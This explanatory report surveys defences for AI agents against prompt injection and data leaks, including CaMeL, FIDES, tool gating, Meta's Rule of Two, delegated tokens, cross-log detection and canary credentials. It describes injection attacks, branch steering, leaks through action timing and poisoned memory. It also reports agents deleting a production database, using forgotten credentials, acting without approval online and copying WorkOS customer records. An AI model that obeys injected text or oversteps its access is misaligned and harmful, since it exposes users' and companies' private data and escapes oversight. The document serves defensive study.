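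Averaged over the four settings, label checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%. By also hiding untrusted values, FIDES raised it to 50%. The paper calls the overall loss modest, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 34 percentage points. FIDES did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1. Its completion rate was then 16 points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same checks, and only 6.3 points lower than that of an ordinary agent without checks.

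Some of the failures were deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. A rule based on where data came from can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one if both come from the same source.

The zeros mostly confirm that the software applied its rules correctly. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew where the attacks would appear. A company labelling its own data cannot know this in advance.

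CaMeL also stops attacks but leaves many ordinary tasks unfinished. When *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, let four attacks through and completed 59 tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with another successor, ELBA, on the 21 Slack tasks.

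| Model | CaMeL with policies | CaMeL without policies | ELBA with policies | ELBA without policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 18 |
| Opus 4.8 | 6 | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 17 | 10 | 16 |
| Sonnet 5 | 4 | 13 | 8 | 14 |

Across the four models, CaMeL completed 61 of a possible 84 tasks without policies and 20 with them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also found that policies halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. All three comparisons come from researchers with a competing system, and the results depend on how they set CaMeL up. In all three, though, policies substantially reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed, even with recent models.

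CaMeL's separate planner may not be essential. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which lets one agent plan and act in the usual loop and completes a similar share of AgentDojo tasks. One attack against it succeeded under the benchmark's scoring. The agent booked the right hotel, but the policy also allowed it to quote a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel.

### Are the checks still needed with newer models?

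In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in October on AgentDojo tasks they had divided among several agents. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, but 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. A company using one of the newer models might conclude that CaMeL's added security no longer justifies completing so many fewer tasks.

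But the benchmark's attacks are fixed and public, and a real attacker can adapt. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a larger test by the security company Gray Swan, in which all 13 leading models followed some injected instructions. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who sends a thousand different emails can expect about five to work. A correct label check would block a forbidden transfer every time.

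The loss in task completion from separating planning from reading also appears to be shrinking. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks shared among several agents, CaMeL without any policies reduced completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of CaMeL's designers worked on this study.

### When one agent instructs another

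Dividing work among agents can break CaMeL's protection even if every agent uses it. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and asked a third agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. A hostile instruction in the database reached the coordinator as untrusted data, so it could not change the coordinator's plan. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

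The labels were lost when data became part of an instruction. The researchers prove that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool if the agents can use the result of one call in the next. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's output.

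When each agent had its own copy of CaMeL, attacks on the divided AgentDojo tasks succeeded 0.2% of the time on average, and every successful attack used this gap. Multi-CaMeL stopped them all. On AssetOpsBench, it reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the two strongest models. This small loss is worth accepting because an attacker could use the gap repeatedly.

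### Who supplies the labels and policies?

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL depends on "users needing to codify and specify security policies and maintain them". Willison finds this worrying because he still has trouble thinking such policies through after two decades of work on application security. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the right policy changes with the task. For example, an agent needs permission to write in one comment box when asked to comment on a software issue, but not when asked to summarise the issue.

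Microsoft is trying to move some of this work to the developers of tools. Its *Information-flow control* describes an optional feature of GitHub's MCP server that labels material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. A policy can then stop an agent from posting publicly once it has read both. This would have blocked the GitHub leaks that Invariant Labs and Noma demonstrated, no matter how the attackers worded their issues. The labelling uses only information that GitHub already has.

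Such broad labels can be wrong. If an employee copies a customer's message into a private repository, an instruction hidden in the message is labeled trusted. The instruction could cause a leak if the policy lets trusted requests share private data.

Tools without built-in labels need more work. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to other MCP servers, but for each tool someone must describe its output, write a function that passes the labels on, and write or choose a policy. A company with 20 average-sized Claude connectors has about 308 tools, so it would have about 924 items to prepare and then update as the connectors change. Microsoft suggests inferring some labels from what developers already declare about their tools, such as whether a tool only reads data. That saves time but relies on the declarations being correct.

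According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), its Agent Framework has included FIDES as an experimental feature since May 2026 and treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a company forgot to label its payroll tool, the checks would let an agent send salary data to anyone. Treating unlabelled data as private and untrusted would be safer, but many tasks would fail until someone added the labels.

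Someone must also decide which actions count as sending data. Costa and colleagues checked only tool calls and treated the answer shown to the user as harmless. The EchoLeak attack sent data out through an image in such an answer. To prevent this, a company would have to treat external images and links as public channels, as Microsoft recommends.

A policy that checks one call at a time can't enforce rules about the order of calls, such as requiring a recent backup before each deletion, unless it also has a record of earlier calls. *CaMeLoT* adds a way to write rules about sequences of calls.

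### Labels that become too restrictive

An agent that reads several sources can end up with data it isn't allowed to send to anyone else. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, contains early sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, which means only Alex may see it. The software won't let the agent reply to Marco without approval.

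This prevents an accidental leak, but it would also block a reply to Marco about lunch. If the agent read ten emails from ten people, Alex would probably be the only permitted reader left. The software has to assume the model may have used anything in its context window, because it can't determine which parts influenced a sentence.

One way around this is to handle each email in a separate conversation and discard that conversation afterwards, so that Priya's figures are not in the context when the agent replies to Marco. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language in which an agent can do this. Another way is to label each field separately. If the shop's courier may read the address but not the payment note, the agent can then send only the address, whereas a single label on the whole record would either block the address or allow the note. Field labels don't normally include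 a purpose, though, so they would still let the agent send the courier an address that the delivery didn't need.

A person can also approve exceptions. Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one is misleading, because products such as GitHub Copilot already ask the user before taking important actions. They counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every important action needed 48.2 approvals on average, while FIDES needed 18.8 because it asked only when a check failed. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES 50.1%. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1% by giving its planner the labels and policies so that it could avoid plans the software would block.

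PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to mark a piece of text as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who approves a long email without reading it carefully also approves any instruction hidden in it. This option works better for short messages that the user has already read.

### Agents that operate a screen

CaMeL and FIDES work best when each tool has a specific function. A policy can check an email's recipient, but an agent that operates a screen may have only tools for clicking and typing. A click could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer.

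In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen, but left out the policies for this reason. They kept the separation between a planner that never sees the screen and a quarantined model that does. Because the planner has to prepare for pop-ups, error messages and unexpected starting points, an average plan had about 40 branches and about 41 tool calls, compared with five tool calls in AgentDojo.

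The researchers tested the CaMeL version on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. It completed 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. In a test with a smaller model, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it resends the full history to the planner at every step.

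A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding new actions, but the attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. For example, if an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the quarantined model may mistake it for one, and the agent then follows the plan and clicks on it. The researchers call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model check the result, but neither reliably stopped the attacks.

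Kolluri and colleagues had better results in a browser. On copies of GitLab and Reddit, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. The software hid all text written by users and left the site's own buttons visible. But the only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read that text.

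Policies may work better if they apply to the requests a browser sends to a website rather than to the agent's clicks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which takes this approach. A request to post a comment identifies the action and its destination, whichever button the agent clicked. The website's developers have to explain what each kind of request does, and desktop programs may have no equivalent requests to check.

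### What an action reveals

Data can also leak through whether an action happens. Suppose Ben tells the agent to invite Dev to a meeting if the payroll total is over budget. The invitation contains no payroll data, but Dev can learn from it that the total is over budget.

FIDES guarantees only that secret data doesn't flow directly into a message. An observer may still learn something about the data from which tools the agent calls, in what order and when. To prevent this, FIDES would have to block almost every outside action after the agent had read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

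CaMeL goes further and can block an invitation whose sending depends on a secret. But Garby and colleagues found that it tracks only the steps a program takes, so a step the program skips because of a secret can reveal the same fact. They also found that CaMeL does not track the code that restarts a blocked plan. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can therefore reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

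A single yes-or-no answer rarely matters, but 20 are enough to identify a six-digit security code, because the code has a million possible values and 20 answers can distinguish 1,048,576 (2²⁰). An attacker would need to control the questions and observe each answer, so this is slower than leaking data through an unguarded image link.

Garby and colleagues built a language that tracks labels through every operation, including those in code the model writes. They proved its security properties and checked the proofs by computer. An agent written in the language completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proofs do not rule out information leaking through whether a program finishes, so a host that automatically restarts failed tasks should limit the number of attempts.

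## Limiting what an agent can reach for each task

CaMeL and FIDES let an agent read private data but restrict where the data may go. A company can also keep data and tools out of the agent's reach until a task needs them. This follows the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, because someone usually grants the agent's permissions before anyone knows which steps the task will take.

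### Why permissions are hard to set in advance

An Android app does a fixed set of jobs. Its developer chooses the permissions beforehand, and a reviewer can read the code to check why the app needs each one. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such code to check. It has only a request in ordinary language, which the user may change partway through the task.

If a user asks an agent to comment on a software issue and then to summarise it, the software has to withdraw the agent's write permission before the second task. It can do this by clearing the context window and working out new permissions from the new request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses whatever it learned during the first task. If the software keeps the context, it also keeps text that strangers wrote on the issue page. A model that chose the new permissions from that context could follow a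 stranger's instruction to widen them.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. For example, a calendar and a staff list may each be harmless, but together they could show who is about to lose their job.

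Granting an agent broad access is the easy way to keep its tasks from failing, but NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that such an agent may take unexpected routes to its goal and delete whole datasets on the way. Even an agent with narrow permissions may find a forgotten credential and use it, as the agent at PocketOS did.

### Showing a tool only when the task needs it

Software can instead decide at each step which tools the agent may call. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) tests one such method, called risk-aware causal gating. Each tool has a record of what it needs before it can run, what it produces and how risky it is. Searching and reading are low-risk, reversible changes to the user's own data are medium-risk, and sending, deleting, sharing and paying are high-risk. Medium- and high-risk tools also need an authorisation, such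 as a confirmed recipient.

In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The software plans four tool calls to find the email, read it, draft a reply and send it. It offers the agent only the next step and hides the sending tool until the recipient is confirmed. If the user had asked only for a summary, the software would never have offered the sending tool, so the agent could not have obeyed an instruction hidden in the email to forward it.

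When several chains would complete the task, the software chooses the one with the lowest score:

score = number of calls + λ × total risk

Each tool call scores 1 plus λ times the tool's risk value, which is 0 for low risk, 1 for medium risk and 4 for high risk. The company sets λ according to how many extra steps it will accept to avoid a risky one. With λ = 2, one high-risk call scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software would choose a chain of six low-risk calls, which scores 6. If an authorisation is missing, the software offers a trusted tool that can supply it, such as one that prompts the user to confirm. If no such tool exists, the software withholds the risky tool and requests help.

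### What the simulated tests measured

Iyer and Babu tested the method in a simulation with 182 tasks and 100 tools for email, calendars and files, all of which returned prepared results. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent was authorised to use it. The researchers attacked each of these 80 tasks with three differently worded injections, 240 attacks in all. In the main test, a simple program replaced the language model and obeyed every injected instruction if the necessary tool was available.

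The researchers compared gating with four other ways to choose tools. One showed the agent every tool, and another showed the ten that best matched the request's keywords. A "state-aware" filter showed every tool whose required inputs were available. Causal filtering showed only tools for the next step towards the goal but ignored risk.

| Method | Tasks completed | Medium- and high-risk tools visible per step | Unauthorised exposures per task | Successful attacks |
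|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100% | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| Keyword match | 100% | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% |
| State-aware | 100% | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% |
| Causal filtering | 100% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% |
| Gating, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0.15 | 0 | 0% |
| Gating, λ = 2 | 100% | 0.18 | 0 | 0% |

Causal filtering, which showed only the next step, accounted for most of the reduction in visible risky tools. Gating then removed the remaining unauthorised exposures. The 25% attack success rate against causal filtering reflects the benchmark's design, in which 20 of the 80 attacked tasks had a dangerous shortcut, so it doesn't estimate how often such attacks work in real products.

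The researchers repeated the comparison with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Every model made the dangerous call in 25% of attacks with causal filtering and in none with gating. The identical results are weak evidence about the models' judgement, because the researchers forced each model to choose a tool where the service allowed it, and the filter may have offered only the dangerous one.

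The protection also depends on who can grant an authorisation. When the researchers let the injected text mark a recipient as confirmed, attacks on the gated agent succeeded 25% of the time, the same rate as with causal filtering. In the benchmark, reading an email can confirm the recipient of a reply, and reading a file can approve its deletion. Iyer and Babu assume that these approvals come from verified metadata or an explicit user action. A company would have to make sure they do, because an email's sender may be the attacker and opening a file doesn't amount to approving its deletion.

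Gating doesn't check what the agent sends once a tool is available. The online shop's agent needs Slack to give the courier an address, so it could still mention the disputed payment in its message. Gating also works poorly when one tool can do many things. A coding agent's command line can read a file or delete a database, so a single risk level doesn't suit both actions. Iyer and Babu have not yet tested the method on a benchmark that other researchers designed, such as AgentDojo.

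### Meta's Rule of Two

Causal gating needs a detailed record of every tool. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets out a simpler test that a designer can apply before building anything. The designer checks whether the agent can (a) process untrustworthy input, (b) reach sensitive systems or private data, and (c) change state or communicate externally. Meta advises that, until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent acting without supervision should have at most two of these properties in a session. The rule is broader than Willison's lethal trifecta because it also counts changes of state, such as deleting a database, even if no data leaves.

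| Permitted pair | Meta's example | Limit on the remaining property | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and private data | Travel assistant | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources | A false answer that the user acts on |
| Untrusted input and outside action | Web research assistant | The browser has no saved logins and little private data | Spam or damage to other people's systems |
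| Private data and outside action | Internal coding agent | Software filters what the agent reads by author | Accidental deletion or oversharing |

In these examples, Meta often restricts the third property rather than removing it. The travel assistant still makes bookings, and Meta would let an email agent send messages to trusted recipients without approval. The protection therefore depends on the restriction, and a trusted recipient may still receive data they aren't entitled to.

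Agents have caused harm without any known hostile input. PocketOS's agent deleted the production database, and Pokee sent an auditor a card number. An agent that only gives answers can also cause a leak, as in Meta's March 2026 incident.

Even an agent without private data can damage outside systems. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that agents took unapproved actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a British government cybersecurity test. These actions included an attempt to add malicious code to a public project.

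The diagram that accompanied the rule labelled every pair "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). That label is too strong. Meta's own text says that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that designers still need least privilege.

Meta also allows an agent to change from one pair of properties to another during a session if it can't change back. For example, an agent could research a topic on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. An agent can also change pairs by starting a new session with an empty context window, but its memory can carry text from the old session into the new one. Suppose an agent saves a note containing an instruction from a stranger's web page, then reads the note in another session where it can open private files and send email. Each session appears to have only two properties,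 but the stranger's instruction has entered the session with access to private files. The ZombieAgent attack used ChatGPT's memory in a similar way. To apply the rule properly, a company has to count memory as untrusted input unless it knows where each entry came from.

### What a person has to approve

If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. Approval at the start of the session would not be enough, because the agent may read a hostile instruction later. The person needs to see the actual recipient and the full content just before the agent sends a message, and the software must prevent the agent from changing either afterwards. Before a deletion, the person needs to see exactly what the agent will delete, including any backups.

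Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without thinking, and that the rule works poorly for background jobs because approval would interrupt them. It is researching "oversight agents" that could do some of the checking. An oversight agent that is also a language model and reads the same hostile text might be misled too.

### A token for the user and the agent

Gating and the Rule of Two restrict what the agent can do, but each service also needs to know whose request it is handling. With delegated identity, a token names both the user and the agent, works at only one service and grants no more than both may do:

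permissions in the token = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

Suppose the shop's manager can read customer records, issue refunds and open staff files. The shop lets its delivery agent read only customer records in the database. A token that lets the agent act for the manager would let it read customer records but not issue refunds. If a warehouse worker who can't read customer records used the same agent, the agent's token wouldn't let it read them either. The database's log would record both who made the request and which agent acted on it.

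This would stop a colleague from using a shared agent to get payroll data, but it checks only the person asking. If a finance director asks about payroll in a team channel, the token lets the agent read the file, and the agent may post the answer where everyone in the channel can see it. Preventing that requires checking everyone who can read the channel, as FIDES does.

Permissions should also narrow when one agent passes work to another. NIST mentions transaction tokens, a developing standard that could carry these limits along a chain of agents. It also mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can describe a permission more precisely than an ordinary scope. A sufficiently precise permission might let the shop's agent read only the delivery address for one order. The database would then not return the payment note, so the agent could not send it to the courier.

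### Requirements and proposals

The current MCP authorization specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires part of this design. The table separates the specification's requirements from ideas that are still advice or proposals.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Use MCP's authorization rules at all | Optional |
| Name the intended server when requesting a token | Required of clients that use the rules |
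| Reject a token issued for another server | Required of servers that use the rules |
| Never pass a client's token on to another service | Required of servers that use the rules |
| Issue short-lived access tokens | Recommended by MCP |
| Request only the scopes needed | Recommended by MCP |
| Give each agent an identity tied to its user | Recommended by NIST, with no matching rule in MCP's authorization specification |
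| Narrow permissions each time an agent delegates | Standards in development |
| Track where an agent's data came from | Possible part of a NIST project |

*Authorization Security Considerations* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires an MCP server to use a separate token when it needs data from another service. A token can be tied to one server only if the authorization server that issues it supports this, and some may not. Under the protocol, developers should not apply these rules to servers that communicate directly with a program on the same computer. Those servers should get their credentials from their environment instead, but NIST warns that people often leave such credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs.

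NIST's work on agent identity is guidance, and much of it is at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the February concept paper, which asked for comments on a possible project, received more than 600 formal responses. The project would produce a practical guide based on working examples from NIST's laboratories. It would first cover agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which are also advisory. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the agency's series on agent identity in October.

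Enterprise Security Tech reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners also advise companies to give each agent its own identity with tightly limited privileges. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take. For example, a token can name the right user and agent without showing whether the user wanted a particular message sent.

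### Dividing one agent into two

A company can also limit an agent by giving some of its work to another agent. The agent described at the start had six sources and five destinations, which made 30 possible routes. Suppose the company divides the sources and destinations as follows.

| Agent | Sources | Destinations | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff agent | Personnel system, calendar, shared drive | Email, Slack | 3 × 2 = 6 |
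| Customer agent | Customer database, mailbox, code repository | Support desk, public issue tracker, web form | 3 × 3 = 9 |

The total falls to 15 routes, and no agent can copy a personnel file to the public issue tracker. But this holds only if the agents can't pass data to each other. If the staff agent can send data to the customer agent, data from its three sources can reach three more destinations, for a total of 15 + 9 = 24. If data can move only the other way, the total is 15 + 6 = 21. If it can move in both directions, all 30 routes return.

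This can happen without a direct connection between the agents. The customer agent can read a mailbox, and the staff agent can email data to it. The company could prevent this by giving the mailbox to the staff agent and the shared drive to the customer agent. There would still be 15 routes, but the staff agent could then read outside email, open personnel files and send messages, a combination known as the lethal trifecta. The swap would be safer if software also restricted the staff agent's email and Slack messages to colleagues.

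The customer agent would also still have the trifecta. A customer's note in the database could contain an instruction to post private code on the public issue tracker. Requiring approval for public posts would address this, and so would giving the tracker to a third agent with no access to private data. Halving the number of routes reduces what one mistake can expose, but it isn't enough to make either agent safe.

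Each agent also needs its own credentials, kept where other agents can't find them. Two agents that run under the same account on one computer may be able to read each other's files, including saved tokens. NIST recommends sandboxes for agents that run locally. If agents need to exchange data, the software should keep the data's labels attached, as multi-CaMeL does.

### What the limits cost

Some tasks will fail or need a person's help. With λ set to 0.5, gating blocked 20 of the 182 simulated tasks, half of those that needed a risky tool. The software chose a shorter but dangerous route, then withheld the tool because its use was not authorised. Raising λ to 2 fixed this in the benchmark, where the researchers knew every tool's effects, but a company's records of its tools may be incomplete. With the division described above, someone must also combine the answers when a question needs both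 the personnel system and the customer database.

Frequent approval requests are another drawback. NIST compares them to attacks in which thieves send repeated login requests until the victim accepts one. If an agent did 20 tasks a day and each included three actions that need approval, the user would see 60 requests a day. Approving one plan per task, which NIST mentions as a possible solution, would reduce that to 20. But a person who approves a plan before the agent has read the data can't check what its messages will contain. Plan approval could cover routine steps, with separate approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

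Setting up and maintaining the limits also takes work. For causal gating, someone has to record each tool's requirements, results, risk level and authorisations. For the 308 tools in the earlier example of 20 connectors, that would mean up to 308 × 4 = 1,232 entries. People may also disagree about the entries, as the benchmark's two labellers did over whether saving a draft was low or medium risk. Iyer and Babu settled such disagreements by choosing the higher level, because an unnecessary confirmation does less harm than a dangerous tool that appears too early.

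Connectors also change after approval. Dropbox added 16 tools, and each would have needed a record before the agent could use it.

For most companies, separate agents with narrow read access are probably a better starting point than gating every tool. An administrator can set them up with existing accounts and permissions, and the access limits still hold when an employee approves a request without reading it. Gating is more useful for an agent that needs many tools but uses the dangerous ones only occasionally.

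## WorkOS and planted credentials: detecting data that has moved

Limits on what an agent can reach protect only the systems where a company has applied them. By October 2026 WorkOS, which makes login software, had moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger security controls, but one sales tool was still on the old platform. An outside researcher's AI agent got into that tool and copied customer records. WorkOS discovered the copying from a surge in queries, after the agent had finished.

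### Five days at WorkOS

Sales staff used the tool to look up and manage customer accounts. It combined data from WorkOS's customer database, support system and conversations with customers. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, the first confirmed access was on 25 October, and the agent retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. That day an employee noticed unusually high usage of one connected system, and the company traced the queries to the tool. WorkOS cut off public access to the tool, and by the end of the next day it had replaced the credentials for connected services and restricted access to all its internally developed tools.

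The agent had obtained contact details, account histories, information about how customers used WorkOS's products, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. WorkOS doesn't specify how many records or customers this involved in its account of the impact.

The company names four gaps in the tool's protection.

| Gap | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| The tool's API was open to the internet | Anyone who found it could send requests |
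| A weak credential meant for local development also worked in production | The agent could log in |
| The API had no limit on the rate of requests | The agent could copy records quickly and in bulk |
| Monitoring missed the first access | Five days passed before anyone noticed |

Closing either of the first two gaps should have kept the agent out, while a rate limit would only have slowed it down. At a limit of 1,000 records an hour, for example, copying 50,000 records would have taken about two days, giving staff longer to notice.

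An alert on 25 October would have given WorkOS five days to close the tool before the bulk retrieval. But an alert based on volume might not have triggered that early, because the agent may have made only a few requests at first. A rule that flagged development credentials used on a production system could have caught the first request.

The logs were more useful afterwards, for checking a researcher's account of the incident. WorkOS's first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, reported signs of an AI-assisted hacking framework and linked to reports of real intrusions by AI agents. The researcher then came forward and said the agent had been running security benchmarks with ARTEX, a framework for testing systems by attacking them, and was never meant to interact with WorkOS. WorkOS and an outside forensics firm compared the researcher's request details and timestamps with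 the logs, and they matched.

WorkOS's logs alone could not have established that the breach was unintended, because attackers have used ARTEX too, including against South Korean banks, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). The logs also cannot show what happened to the data after it left. The company has only the researcher's word that all copies are gone.

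### Why separate logs can each look normal

The sales tool had permission to query WorkOS's customer database, so the database's log would probably have shown an approved program running an unusual number of ordinary queries. Someone could recognise a theft only by connecting those queries with the requests sent to the tool from outside.

The same problem can arise with a company's own agent. Suppose the manager of the online shop asks about one late order, and the agent reads 400 customer records and posts them as a file in the Slack channel that the shop shares with the courier. The database log contains 400 reads by an approved token, fewer than the weekly sales report requires. The Slack log contains one file in a channel where the agent posts a delivery list every day. The host's log contains an ordinary question from the manager. Only a record that joins the three logs shows that the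 agent responded to a question about one order by sending 400 customers' details to another company.

| Field | Entry in this example | Where the shop would find it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The manager | The agent's host |
| Agent | The delivery agent | The host, and each service if the agent has its own identity |
| Credential | One token for the database and another for Slack | Each service's log, for its own token |
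| Source | Customer database | The database log |
| Destination | A channel that includes the courier's staff | The Slack log |
| Data type | Addresses, phone numbers and payment notes | The database log |
| Volume | 400 records | The database log, because Slack counts one file |

The host can join these entries by giving each task a number and storing it with every tool call and any reference the service returns. Without a shared number, an investigator has to match entries by time. That is unreliable when an agent works on several tasks at once, and it fails if the agent saves data to memory and sends it a week later.

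Data type is the hardest field to fill in, because the agent may have summarised or reworded the records before posting them. The labels that FIDES and CaMeL attach to data would solve this. The list of destinations also needs updating when a connector gains tools after approval.

The joined log should record types and amounts of data, not the data itself, or it becomes another store of private records that could be stolen. The credentials it monitors must also have no access to it. In the Drift breach, the attackers deleted the export job, and Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft only because other logs survived.

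Some thefts involve more systems than one company can monitor. The Hacker News reported in August 2026 that a single server had been taking records from Salesforce and ServiceNow customer portals in several industries for more than a year. The case did not involve a company's AI agent, but it shows how comparing logs can help. All the requests came from one address and identified their software in the same way, so a company that used both services could have searched both logs for them.

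### Ten harmful calls in a million

Software can search a joined log for suspicious transfers, but even an accurate detector is hard to use because harmful transfers are usually rare. Suppose a large company's agents make one million tool calls a day, of which ten are harmful. A detector that catches 99% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day.

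true alerts = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in a thousand is genuine. If each alert takes two minutes to check, the company needs about 334 hours of work a day, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts. Each person would see a genuine alert about once every four days, and many would stop looking carefully.

Catching the remaining 1% of harmful calls would add one true alert every ten days. Reducing false alarms matters far more. For half the alerts to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless calls.

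A second check can help. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first check's, about 9.8 true alerts and 100 false ones pass both, so roughly one in eleven is genuine. Real checks are seldom independent, though. For example, an accountant's quarterly export might trigger one check because of its size and the other because of its destination.

Judging whole tasks instead of single calls also helps when many calls together cause the harm. The agent at WorkOS sent many rapid requests on 30 October. Each may have looked like a salesperson's query, but the total was unusual enough that an employee noticed it without an alert.

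### Two million prompts with planted secrets

A planted credential, often called a canary, causes far fewer false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. ai.rud.is (2026) describes an AWS role that exists only for thieves to find. Its policy denies every action, so any attempt to use it fails and triggers an alert. In that case, the thieves' software tested stolen credentials within seconds by trying to run an AI model.

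The security company Dragos used planted credentials to find out who reads the text that customers send to AI models. When an outside company runs an agent's model, it receives the records the agent reads, even if the agent never posts a message. The earlier count of 30 routes did not include this recipient.

In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports results from about two million prompts. Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Each prompt contained a unique web address and unique credentials, including AWS keys for empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them. An attempt to use a web address or credential therefore identified the prompt it came from, along with the model, privacy setting and service that had received it.

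Dragos also traced the companies that passed each request along. Any system that loaded an image linked in the request revealed its network address, and deliberately faulty requests produced error messages that revealed more of the intermediaries. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos could not identify.

Thieves used planted AWS keys that Dragos had sent to three providers, companies that run models for others. None of the three knew of a breach until Dragos told them. The earliest theft was in mid-July. In the largest, someone took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and these requests contained about 200 keys. The thieves tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored data and passwords, and tried to create new users to keep their access.

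Some of the stolen requests at the other two providers had Zero Data Retention turned on, a setting meant to prevent routine storage of prompts and answers. Moore comments that "a privacy flag doesn’t help when the attacker is already inside." In the October theft, some keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, no rule about storage could have protected those keys.

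Secrets sent to two of the providers were used together almost immediately on a single rented server. Dragos concluded that one attacker had probably broken into both. Neither provider could have learned this from its own logs, but Dragos had a record of every secret it had sent to each.

### What the planted secrets cannot show

The evidence is weaker when someone only opens a planted link. Systems at an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened links from more than half the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those with privacy settings. Dragos treats this as a failure to respect customers' choices. But according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account, the AI company MiniMax said its security monitoring had logged web addresses from some requests and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax found no sign that prompts or answers had reached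 a third party, apart from the visited addresses. It has since turned the system off on the affected routes and deleted the logged addresses.

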